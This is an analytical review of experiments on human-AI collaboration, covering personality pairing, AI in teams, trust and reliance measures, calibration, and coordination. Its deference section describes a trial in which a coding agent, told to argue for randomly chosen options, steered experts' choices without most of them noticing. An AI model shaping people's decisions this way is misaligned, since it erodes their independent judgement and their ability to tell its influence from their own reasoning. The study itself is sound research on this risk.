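*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), published in PNAS in 2026, reports another experiment from the same 1,258 sessions with an agent. Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each agent, the software randomly set each trait separately, with equal odds that the instructions would describe someone high or low on it. The participants filled in a ten-question personality test.

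The agent's traits mattered by themselves. People produced better text with agents instructed to be extraverted and worse text with agents instructed to be conscientious. The paper focuses, however, on combinations of human and agent traits, and the three largest effects were all harmful. Ad quality fell when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent (by 0.39 standard deviations), when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one (0.29), and when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one (0.26). Some other combinations helped, such as conscientious people working with a conscientious agent. Neither pairing similar personalities nor pairing opposites consistently improved the work.

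These effects are easy to overestimate because the model scores each human trait from 0 to 1. An effect of 0.39 compares the most extraverted person possible with the least. People's scores typically differ from the average by about a fifth of the scale, and a difference of that size would have an effect of about 0.08.

It is also odd that such a mild treatment had any visible effect. Ju and Aral found that the instructions changed the agents' messages by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. Their analysis of the chats suggests one explanation. In the three worst combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more, so people may have missed out on useful criticism. But this explanation came from looking back at the results, and Ju and Aral say they couldn't fully have predicted which pairings would matter. They tested 25 combinations for each outcome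 and corrected for the number of tests, but a new sample with the three pairings named in advance would be a much better check than any correction.

No combination reliably affected how participants rated the teamwork, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the effect on the ads.

The paper also estimates the commercial value of a good match as a 2.7 per cent higher click rate. This figure is again the product of two estimates, the 0.39 from the laboratory and a 7 per cent rise in clicks for each standard deviation of text quality. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release, mentions that Ju and Aral's company is developing technology to personalise AI. It also attributes a 30-cent reduction in the cost of a click to better text, whereas the paper attributes the reduction to better images.

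### Crossing AI with a human colleague

Unlike the advertising study, an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included people working alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes one-day online workshops, held between May and July 2024, in which employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as nappies or razors. The best proposals went to the heads of those units. The analysis covers 791 people, who worked alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early product teams at the company usually do.

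Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal. Experts with business and technical backgrounds then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. Each proposal got more than three scores on average. The table gives how far average quality was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
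|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (154 people) | 0.37 (155 people) |
| Two people | 0.24 (115 pairs) | 0.39 (126 pairs) |

The table shows the gain from adding AI across each row and from adding a colleague down each column. Adding AI produced a gain of 0.37 for people working alone and 0.15 for pairs. Adding a colleague produced a gain of 0.24 without AI and 0.02 with it.

A comparison of only two groups could not have shown this. If the company had tested only lone employees without AI against pairs with it, it would have seen a gain of 0.39 but could not have separated the effect of the AI from that of the colleague. The advertising experiment in effect compares the bottom left cell (one person with AI) with the top right (a pair without it). At Procter & Gamble that comparison gives a difference of 0.13 in favour of the person with AI, but it does not show whether adding either the colleague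 or the AI improved on working alone.

With all four cells, researchers can also calculate the interaction, which is how much the value of AI changes when a colleague is present:

$$(0.39 - 0.24) - (0.37 - 0) = -0.22.$$

If the benefits of AI and a colleague added up, the interaction between them would be zero. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that AI provides some of what a colleague provides, and suggest that this accounts for roughly 60 per cent of AI's benefit to people working alone. They call the split indicative, but even that may be too strong. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.55 to 0.10 for the interaction, so the benefits may well add up. The 0.15 gain that pairs got from AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.24).

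Even a firmly established negative interaction would have another explanation. A mediocre proposal is easier to improve than a good one, so any second source of help might add less than the first. A checklist and a longer deadline could produce the same pattern, so the interaction alone would not be evidence that the language model acted as a teammate.

### What changed besides quality

AI also affected the kind of proposals people wrote. When working alone without AI, research staff leaned toward technical solutions and commercial staff toward marketing ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI when working alone, and almost nothing from a colleague when neither had AI. This is the study's best evidence that a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge a colleague would bring.

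The finished proposals were also much longer with AI, which added about 500 words to the 380 or so that people working alone wrote without it. The judges may have mistaken length or fluency for quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that longer proposals didn't score higher among people without AI, and that the five initial ideas were already better with AI before anyone developed them. The second point is more convincing, because few people without AI can have written close to 900 words, so the first is weak evidence about proposals of that length.

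AI didn't help people judge their own ideas. Pairs without it picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. A random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time. Those with AI still picked better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from. Scoring only the final proposal would therefore miss a possible loss of judgement. People with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better.

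Having both a colleague and AI may matter more for reaching the top tenth of proposals than it does on average. About 15 per cent of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent from people working alone without AI. Pairs with AI also did better than people working alone with AI, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Their lead over pairs without AI was even less certain.

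Participants also reported their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more for people working alone with AI than for people working alone without it. Compared with that same group without AI, the rise was 0.27 standard deviations larger for pairs without AI and 0.64 larger for pairs with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues interpret this as AI filling part of a colleague's social role. A more mundane explanation is that the employees had signed up for the day to learn about generative AI, and only half of them used it. Those who did also had an hour of training in writing prompts, so every effect of AI in this study includes any effect of the training.

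The four conditions don't include GPT-4 working alone, so they show augmentation but can't show synergy. This comparison matters because the chatbot wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals, and the experiment doesn't measure how GPT-4's own proposals would have scored.

### An AI member in a group of three

Both of these studies gave the AI to one person or one pair and mainly measured the output. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nia Nixon and colleagues released in July 2026, examines how the humans interact with each other. Graffius (2026) describes the design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. About 80 undergraduates, under random nicknames, spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr",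 a persona running on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

The researchers analysed the chats by comparing the meaning of each message with that of earlier messages. This shows whether people take up what others have said, repeat themselves or bring in something new. Clever Lamarr talked more than anyone else in its groups. Its messages mostly followed from its own earlier ones, added the least new information and had the least content per word. The two students in those groups responded less to each other than students in the all-human groups did. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status, and felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat. The change appeared almost as soon as the discussion began.

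The main weakness, as Graffius points out, is that the groups with an AI also had one fewer human. Three students can form three pairs but two can form only one, so some of the difference may come from the missing student rather than the AI. The researchers calculated their measures per student, which only partly corrects for this. One remedy, suggested by the crossed design from Procter & Gamble, is to add groups of two students without an AI. If those students responded to each other as much as students in groups of three, the AI would be the likelier cause of the difference.

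The AI's talkativeness also may not have caused the damage. The experiment didn't vary it, so students who felt ignored may have gone quiet and left the AI to fill the silence. The study also tested only one persona, on a weak model that could write only about 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, at a time. Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, seems right to conclude that the study is a warning against adding a verbose agent with no defined role to a new group, and that it is little evidence about AI teammates in general.

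*Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster from April 2026, describes an experiment in which undergraduates solved a structured problem by chat in randomly formed teams, with or without an AI member. Students in all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more fairly than students in teams with an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 905 people in teams of three, some of which included undisclosed AI members. A contrarian AI made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion, while a supportive one improved it. How an AI behaves therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the team includes one.

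This fits poorly with the results of the advertising sessions, where the worst ads came from pairings in which the agent pushed back less. An agent that objects may improve the work but make the conversation worse. No experiment has yet varied the agent's willingness to object and measured the quality of both the work and the conversation, so advice to make agents more agreeable or more critical is still mostly guesswork.

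### Three meanings of performance

| Study | What counted as performance | Who judged it | What a score for the finished product misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | Number of ads, quality of text and images, clicks | Online raters and users of X | Ads becoming more alike; people instructing more and writing less |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Quality of a product proposal | Experts who didn't know the conditions | Poorer choice among one's own ideas; lower confidence; better mood |
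| Nixon and colleagues | No strong measure of the decision itself | The students, and software that analysed the chat | Nearly everything the study found |

The effects in the last column differ in kind. Similarity between ads is a property of the whole set, so no rating of a single ad could reveal it. This similarity does not affect a campaign that needs one good ad, but it may be a serious problem for one that needs twenty different ads. Poor selection matters only if people have to choose without outside help. A company that sends all five ideas to a panel would keep AI's advantage and avoid the weakness.

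The social effects are harder to assess. If two students feel less valued after 18 minutes with a chatbot, that matters to them, but each of these experiments ended within a day, so it isn't known whether the students would work together less well the following week.

The enthusiasm of the Procter & Gamble employees doesn't contradict the students' discouragement, because the employees reported how excited they were about a task and the students reported whether they felt they belonged to a group. The employees also chose when to consult their AI, whereas Clever Lamarr spoke whether or not anyone wanted it to.

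### Were these AIs teammates or tools?

That last difference underlies a common objection. The chatbot at Procter & Gamble did nothing until someone typed a prompt. It had no task of its own, and the employees could have written the whole proposal without it, as half of them did. By the stricter definitions of a human-AI team, it merely assisted. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a "cybernetic teammate" because people who used it got several of the benefits that a colleague brings: better proposals, broader expertise and a better mood. But a good reference library would also help a chemist think about marketing, so a tool can bring some of these benefits without having a colleague's role.

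GPT-4o had a stronger claim to being a teammate in the advertising study, since it could start a conversation or rewrite a headline unprompted, but its instructions required it to ask first, and it couldn't submit anything. Clever Lamarr was the most like an ordinary member, with the same chat box as everyone else. It appears to have contributed the least, so treating an AI as a member evidently doesn't by itself make it useful.

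Whatever the chatbot is called, giving it to employees along with an hour's training raised the quality of their proposals. But the objection does limit what the experiment can show about agents that hold a role of their own, fail to deliver their work, or disagree with a colleague about what to do next, because the chatbot had no opportunity to do any of those things.

### Stronger agents

The models in these experiments were GPT-4, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Some of the results probably depend on these models' limitations. GPT-4o judged pictures poorly, and a better model might remove the image disadvantage. Clever Lamarr's padding looks like a fault of a small model with a crude persona. Other results depend less on the model's ability. Replacing a student with an AI still leaves a group with one fewer student,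 and texts may still converge if everyone works with the same model.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests current models on skills including handling conflict, taking initiative and taking over a task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores highest, at 82.2, and Anthropic's much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 51.7. The leading models rarely give in when a teammate pushes them to do something unsafe. Other failures are more ordinary. In some runs, a model never mentioned the problem, such as a teammate who quietly needed help. In others, it mentioned the problem but then went along with what the teammate wanted, much as GPT-4o seems to have done in the worst personality pairings.

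The partners and judges in this benchmark appear to be models too, so its scores may be no better at predicting performance with people than cross-play scores were in Overcooked. Ju and Aral propose an experiment that would help, in which only the agent's ability varies. For the advertising task, this would mean randomly assigning people GPT-4o or a 2026 model under identical instructions, and adding a group that works alone.

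## Measuring trust and reliance

In the advertising study, people left more of the writing to GPT-4o after praising something it wrote. The praise suggests trust, which is an attitude, while handing over the writing is reliance, which is an action. Many papers measure one and draw conclusions about the other, but a person can have either without the other.

In an experiment, people who rely on a machine out of necessity would look as if they trust it. In the tile puzzle, a human Worker can't see the target pattern, so they have to follow GPT-4.1's directions even if they think the model is bad at the task. A radiologist with a long backlog may accept an AI's readings because there is no time to look twice. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that busy people fall back on a machine because they have no attention to spare.

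People can also trust a machine without relying on it. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that people hand a task to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose a radiologist rates her trust in an AI at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 9, while a trainee rates the AI at 4 and himself at 2. The trainee would use the AI and the radiologist would not, even though she trusts it more. People also tend to do more themselves when the stakes are high, whatever they think of the machine.

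Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust using a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations. In this model, a person judges another's ability, benevolence and integrity, and combines this judgement with their own general readiness to trust. The resulting trust leads to action if it outweighs the risk they see, and the outcome changes their judgement for next time. Trust is only one of the model's six parts, so a number reported as "trust" may well measure one of the other five.

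### Questionnaires

The obvious way to find out whether people trust an agent is to ask them. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure was a question the researchers had written themselves, usually a single one about how much the person trusts the system. Even if such questions are good, nobody can tell whether a 5 in one study means the same as a 5 in another. One established single question, from research on industrial plants, is "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Researchers use longer questionnaires to try to measure the reasons behind the answer.

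| Questionnaire | Number of questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and Self-Confidence Scale | 2 | Trust in the machine; confidence in doing the task oneself |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test | 9 | How well the person understands the system; how well it performs |
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | 12 | Reliability and integrity, but also whether the system is deceptive or likely to cause harm |
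| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 | Performance and moral qualities; people can skip what doesn't apply |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 | Understandability, competence, reliability, personal attachment, faith |
| Trust Perception Scale for Human-Robot Interaction | 40, or 14 in a short form | How often, as a percentage, a robot will behave in certain ways |

The timing of a trust question matters nearly as much as its content. Before the task, people have no experience of the agent, so their answers reflect a general attitude toward machines. These answers are a useful baseline, because a final rating of 5 means something different for someone who started at 3 than for someone who started at 7. Afterward, people have to sum up the whole task in one number, and may remember mostly the agent's last mistake. Asking during the task avoids this problem, but the interruption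 can make people perform worse. Some researchers therefore ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, which takes a second to answer and can be repeated dozens of times.

The questionnaire itself can also produce a high rating. The 12-item checklist is the most used trust questionnaire with a published source, but later research found that it is biased toward positive answers and less sensitive to changes than some alternatives. Its scoring also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust, so researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12. Other studies suggest that trust and distrust are partly separate. A person might think an agent very competent and still suspect it of working for somebody else, and the average would hide both opinions.

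Existing trust scales are difficult to apply to AI teammates. Scales written for machines mostly measure whether people find them reliable, predictable and accurate, while scales written for people also cover benevolence and integrity. It makes little sense to ask whether a steam pump controller has one's interests at heart. The question makes some sense for a language model that chats, argues and edits a shared document, but people may answer it with different things in mind, such as the model's manner, the company that made it, or the researcher who wrote its instructions. Leaving the question out is also risky, because an accurate agent can still push people toward its own preferences. Letting people mark a question as not applicable is a sensible compromise, although different people's scores are then based on different questions.

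Kohn and colleagues also restrict their review to one person supervising a machine, which they say differs from working with a machine in a team. Most of the questionnaires they cover predate chatbots like those in the language-model experiments, so researchers who use these questionnaires to study such chatbots are assuming that the questionnaires still work.

### Behaviour

Experiments with AI agents already record most of what people do, so behavioural measures take little extra work and don't interrupt anyone. Kohn and colleagues list nine such measures, and the table gives those that are easiest to use with a teammate.

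| What the software records | When | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a recommendation | After each piece of advice | Trust | The person already agreed, was too busy to think, or had no alternative |
| Leaving the agent to work undisturbed | Throughout the task | Trust | Inattention or overload |
| Checking the agent's work | Before accepting it | Distrust | Boredom, or checking costs nothing |
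| Taking over from the agent | During the agent's work | Distrust | The person has time to spare or prefers to do it |
| Giving the agent a task | When work comes up | Trust | Low confidence in one's own ability |
| Time taken to accept or reject advice | After each piece of advice | Quick answers mean trust | An easy case, or a hurry to finish |
| Sending the agent money that may be tripled | Usually after the task | Trust | Generosity or a taste for gambling |

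The literature often uses narrower terms for the top two rows. "Compliance" is acting on an alarm or a recommendation, and "reliance" is doing nothing while the machine gives no alarm. The distinction is useful because one can change without the other. People who get many false alarms from an AI may learn to ignore its alarms but still trust that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

A fast response can count as trust in one measure and distrust in another. Someone who accepts advice quickly presumably trusts it, because they didn't stop to think. But someone who reacts slowly to an emergency in the agent's part of the job may also trust the agent, because they had stopped watching. The evidence on slow reactions is mixed, and some researchers advise against using them to measure trust.

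Checking is easier to interpret when it carries a penalty. In some experiments, a person who checks the agent's work loses 30 seconds. Someone who checks repeatedly anyway probably has doubts about the work. Without a penalty, a person with little else to do might check everything just to stay busy.

A few studies have used the team's score as a measure of trust. If an AI never makes a mistake, the team does better the more the person follows it, so a high score suggests trust. This inference fails if the AI sometimes makes mistakes, because the person can then raise the score by ignoring it when it is wrong.

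### Signals from the body

Researchers can use sensors to take readings during the task without stopping to question participants. They have tried skin sweat, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, but none of these is specific to trust. A pilot's heart might speed up because he doubts the machine, because the mission is dangerous, or because he has just had coffee. Kohn and colleagues list skin and heart readings as possible signs of both trust and perceived risk, which is a problem because a person can see great risk and still trust the agent completely.

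Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, combined many signals, hoping they would be more informative together than any one alone. Twelve people monitored a simulated system that sorted satellite data by whether it showed troop movements. Two new classifications arrived every 30 seconds. Participants could accept them or open one for review, which brought up a visual image, a thermal image, some data about the satellite and the system's stated confidence. Meanwhile, they had to pick places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so each review took time away from that task.

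Each participant attended four sessions, each with what they believed was a different system. Two of the systems were right 84 per cent of the time and two 67 per cent. Within each pair, one used natural language and the other a terse, robotic style, because the researchers wanted to affect participants' feelings about the system as well as their judgements of its accuracy. Sensors measured participants' heart activity, breathing, sweat, brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain and gaze, and participants reported their trust on a slider.

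From 2,304 observations, Rindfuss and colleagues chose the most useful signals and fitted a linear model that predicts the slider rating. They tested it on trials that it hadn't seen, using

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a rating, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average rating. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. The model reached 0.64. Its squared errors were 64 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average, which leaves a typical error of about 0.6 standard deviations. This is good enough to notice large swings in trust but not small ones.

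However, the unseen trials came from the same 12 people. Rindfuss and colleagues didn't test the model on anyone new, which they name as the next step. Doing so could make a large difference, because if one participant usually puts the slider near 80 and another near 40, a model can do well by recognising who is wearing the sensors. The researchers had also collected age, sex, personality scores and experience with video games, which would be enough to tell 12 people apart. The model also had access to button clicks, including how people responded to the system's classifications, so its success isn't evidence that physiological signals alone can predict trust.

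Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, avoided the problem of differences between people by fitting a separate model to each of ten students. The students oversaw a simulated robot arm placing coloured cubes on a rack in a scenario set on the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy was either 90 or 30 per cent, and students could move a slider at any time to rate their trust in it. Measures of correlated activity between distant parts of the brain predicted the ratings better than signal strength did. But students would tend to move the slider just after the robot misplaced a cube, so the model may partly have detected surprise or the intention to move the mouse. The method also requires each new student to spend an hour rating their trust before a model can be fitted to them.

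Both studies present sensors as an improvement on questionnaires, which interrupt people and are given too rarely, but both trained their models to reproduce participants' slider ratings. Rindfuss and colleagues call surveys the "gold standard" and treat the ratings as the truth. If the ratings go up because participants are being polite, the model learns to detect politeness. When the sensor and slider readings differ, the researchers have to count the difference as a sensor error, so the method can never show that the slider rating was wrong.

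A sensor trained on trust ratings could still be useful for estimating those ratings between questions. To show that it measures trust, researchers would need a test that doesn't depend on the ratings. They could check whether the sensor predicts who will take over from the agent or choose it again next week. They could also double the workload while keeping the agent's reliability the same. The sensor's reading should then stay roughly the same if it measures trust, but rise sharply if it measures strain.

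### Calibrated trust in the X-ray example

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, so that a person neither accepts its mistakes nor rejects its help. More trust therefore isn't always better. The example of the doctor and the AI with the 100 X-rays shows why a single figure for calibration can mislead.

Working alone, the doctor gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 34 X-rays, of which the AI is right on 22 and the doctor on 12. Suppose the doctor rightly follows the AI on 18 of those 22 and wrongly follows it on 10 of those 12. Both are right on another 58, so the team scores 58 + 18 + 2 = 78.

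The doctor followed the AI about as often when its advice was bad (10 of 12 disagreements, or 83 per cent) as when it was good (18 of 22, or 82 per cent). The overall rate of 82 per cent (28 of 34) looks like almost perfect calibration because it is close to the AI's 80 per cent accuracy. Someone who had chosen at random whether to follow the AI, with the same overall chance of following it, would also have scored about 78 on average.

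The calculation is easier to see in symbols. If $a$ is the share of good advice that the doctor follows when they disagree, and $b$ the share of bad advice, then the score is

$$T = 58 + 22a + 12(1 - b),$$

and $a - b$ shows how well the doctor tells good advice from bad.

| Doctor | Good advice followed ($a$) | Bad advice followed ($b$) | $a - b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | 18 of 22 | 10 of 12 | −0.02 | 78 |
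| Sceptical | 8 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 0.36 | 78 |
| Ignores the AI | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 22 of 22 | 12 of 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Always chooses correctly | 22 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 1 | 92 |

The sceptical doctor gets the same score as the doctor in the example but needs different help. She never accepts bad advice but also rejects most good advice, so she might benefit from evidence that the AI is better than she thinks. The doctor in the example already follows the AI readily. More trust would bring him to 80 at most, and to do better than that he needs a way to tell which suggestions to doubt.

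The AI's overall accuracy of 80 per cent was also the wrong figure to compare with how often the doctor follows it when they disagree. In those cases the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time (22 of 34), because many of its correct answers are on easy cases that the doctor also gets right. Following it in 65 per cent of disagreements wouldn't be ideal either. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad does best by following all of it, since the AI is right in most disagreements. Calibration therefore has to be judged case by case, as a doctor who correctly estimates the system's overall accuracy may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

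Thirty-four disagreements from one doctor are also too few for a firm conclusion. If he had rejected one more bad suggestion, $b$ would have fallen from 83 to 75 per cent, and he would have appeared slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Why the person has to answer first

To calculate $a$ and $b$, the researcher has to know which X-rays the doctor would have got right without the AI, but many experiments record only the final answer. In this example, the doctor's final answer matches the AI's on 94 of the 100 X-rays, which overstates the doctor's reliance because the two agreed on 66 of them from the start.

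Splitting the matches by whether the AI was right doesn't solve this. The doctor who ignores the AI completely still matches it on 58 of the 80 X-rays that it gets right (73 per cent) and on 8 of the 20 that it gets wrong (40 per cent). A researcher without his earlier answers might conclude that he is rather good at spotting bad advice. Some researchers therefore count a person as complying only when they first gave their own answer, the AI disagreed, and they switched to the AI's answer.

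But asking for that first answer can change what it is meant to measure. A doctor who has to answer first may study the X-ray more carefully than she would with the AI's reading already on the screen. She may also defend her answer once she has written down "no fracture". Both would make her rely on the AI less than in ordinary work. Or, if she knows that the AI's answer comes next, she may jot down a guess, which would make her look worse alone and more dependent on the AI than she is.

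Researchers can collect the first answers weeks earlier, mixed in with other cases, so that people have forgotten them. This works for X-rays but not for a conversation or a game, where the same situation never comes up again in the same form. A simpler check is to ask a random half of the participants for a first answer and compare final scores between the two halves. If the scores differ, asking for a first answer has had an effect. A separate group working without AI can provide the average score of 70, but it can't show which 70 X-rays a particular doctor would have got right.

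### Measuring deference when no answer is correct

All of these calculations need a right answer, but much expert work has none, or none that anyone will learn in time. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial designed for such decisions. All three researchers did the work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and the agent in the trial was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

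Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all members or end it. About 40 per cent of farms had signed up, and the service would be worth extending if it raised productivity by 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst worked with the AI agent for about an hour and then made a recommendation.

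*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms by their change over time or by their level after statistical adjustment. They could estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, so together the choices could easily determine which side of the board's threshold it fell on.

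The analysts didn't know that a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, or that the agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option. The instructions barred it from inventing data or hiding awkward results, and allowed it to change its mind if the evidence clearly went against the option.

The coin flip makes it possible to measure influence without deciding who was right. Call the two options A and B. The effect of the agent's lean is

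$$P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{agent leans A}) - P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{agent leans B}).$$

If every analyst prefers harvest per hectare and ignores the agent, they all choose it whichever way the coin falls, and the difference is zero. They still match the agent half the time, because it suggests their favourite half the time, so 50 per cent agreement, not zero, means no influence. If every analyst follows the agent's suggestion, the difference is 100 percentage points.

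In the trial, the analysts went with the agent's lean on 86 per cent of the four choices, and the difference was 72 points. If nobody chose an option because the agent leaned against it, about 72 in every 100 choices depended on the coin. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's lean by luck, bringing the total to 86. The headline of 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an excited Chinese news report, claims that AI controlled 86 per cent of the experts' key decisions, but that figure includes the lucky matches. The report also gives a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 83 points for the difference, so even the lower end is a very large effect.

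Without the coin flip, the researchers could not have detected the agent's influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that when the researchers gave the agent no lean, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, counting the final recommendation as the fifth. If analysts working with that agent had also chosen those options, nobody could have told whether they were following it or choosing what competent analysts prefer anyway. This consistency also means that ten teams using the same model might reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

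#### Persuasion or deference

The trial shows that the agent changed people's choices. It doesn't show that they chose badly, since both options were defensible, or that they gave in without thinking. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may just have gone along.

Many analysts seem to have had no firm view to give up. The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77 per cent of the choices, and on 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference first, analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, but when the agent recommended something else on two of the choices, the analyst replied, "Okay,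 let use you recomendation".

People sometimes change their minds without anyone disagreeing, so the 6 per cent has to be subtracted. This leaves an effect of about 53 points, smaller than the 72 for all choices. Committing to an answer may help people resist changing it, as it might with the doctor and the X-rays. But nobody assigned these analysts to speak first, and those who did probably already had stronger opinions.

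The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended that, against 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. This difference could be chance (p = 0.069), and by then the estimate made the recommendation less open to argument. The agent still seems to have affected the recommendations through the earlier choices. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, the four coin flips alone predicted which one in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the 72-point result.

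#### What the analysts said about it

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the chat. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, but 77 per cent repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every lean were about as confident in their conclusions (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

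The evidence that the analysts didn't know they were being influenced is weaker. People asked why they chose an option normally give a reason without saying where they heard it. Some of the repeated arguments may also be standard ones that an analyst might have given anyway. And the question about ownership concerned the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was uncertain. Still, a reader of these explanations would seldom have guessed that an agent had a part in the decisions. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

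Trust ratings would not have filled the gap. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither the analysts' trust in AI nor their experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, though with 50 people the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Experts in other fields can be swayed too. An article in The Transmitter describes estate agents who valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the estate agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it.

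The analysts had good reason to trust the agent with the code. Only 3 of the 50 who used it made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without AI, and their median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. But an analyst who has watched the agent write correct code for half an hour could easily extend that trust to its opinion on how to weight the farms, which was no better than a coin flip. A questionnaire that asks only how reliable the agent is would produce a high score without detecting this misplaced trust.

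The 72 points come from one task with invented data, and from analysts who knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent, and no group of analysts worked with a human colleague who had the same instructions. A confident colleague who speaks first and knows the data might sway people nearly as much, so adding that group would show how much of the deference is specific to AI. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could argue for both options or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. The same coin-flip design could test whether either change reduces the 72 points.

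## Measuring coordination over time

Measures of one person's opinions or decisions, such as trust ratings or counts of accepted recommendations, do not show whether team members' actions fit together. That also depends on timing. For example, if a navigator sends the correct altitude a minute after the aircraft has passed its target, the team misses the photograph.

Nancy Cooke and colleagues have used a flight simulator in Arizona to study teams since the late 1990s, and have run some of the most detailed experiments on this problem there. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three experiments in which the pilot was either a machine or a person whom the rest of the team believed to be a machine.

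### Three people and one aircraft

The team flies a simulated drone and has 40 minutes to photograph as many ground targets as it can. A normal mission has 11 to 13 targets. The members sit at separate consoles and can communicate only by text chat.

| Role | Job | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Plans the route and knows the limits on speed, altitude and distance for each target | Whether the last photograph was good |
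| Pilot | Controls heading, speed and altitude | The next target and its limits, and the speed and altitude that suit the camera |
| Photographer | Adjusts the camera and takes the picture | An aircraft at the right speed and altitude, close enough to the target |

Information should pass in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, and then the pilot and photographer negotiate the speed and altitude. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it was good, so that they can move on. The early steps have to happen well before the aircraft reaches the target, because the photographer can't take the picture while the speed or altitude is still changing.

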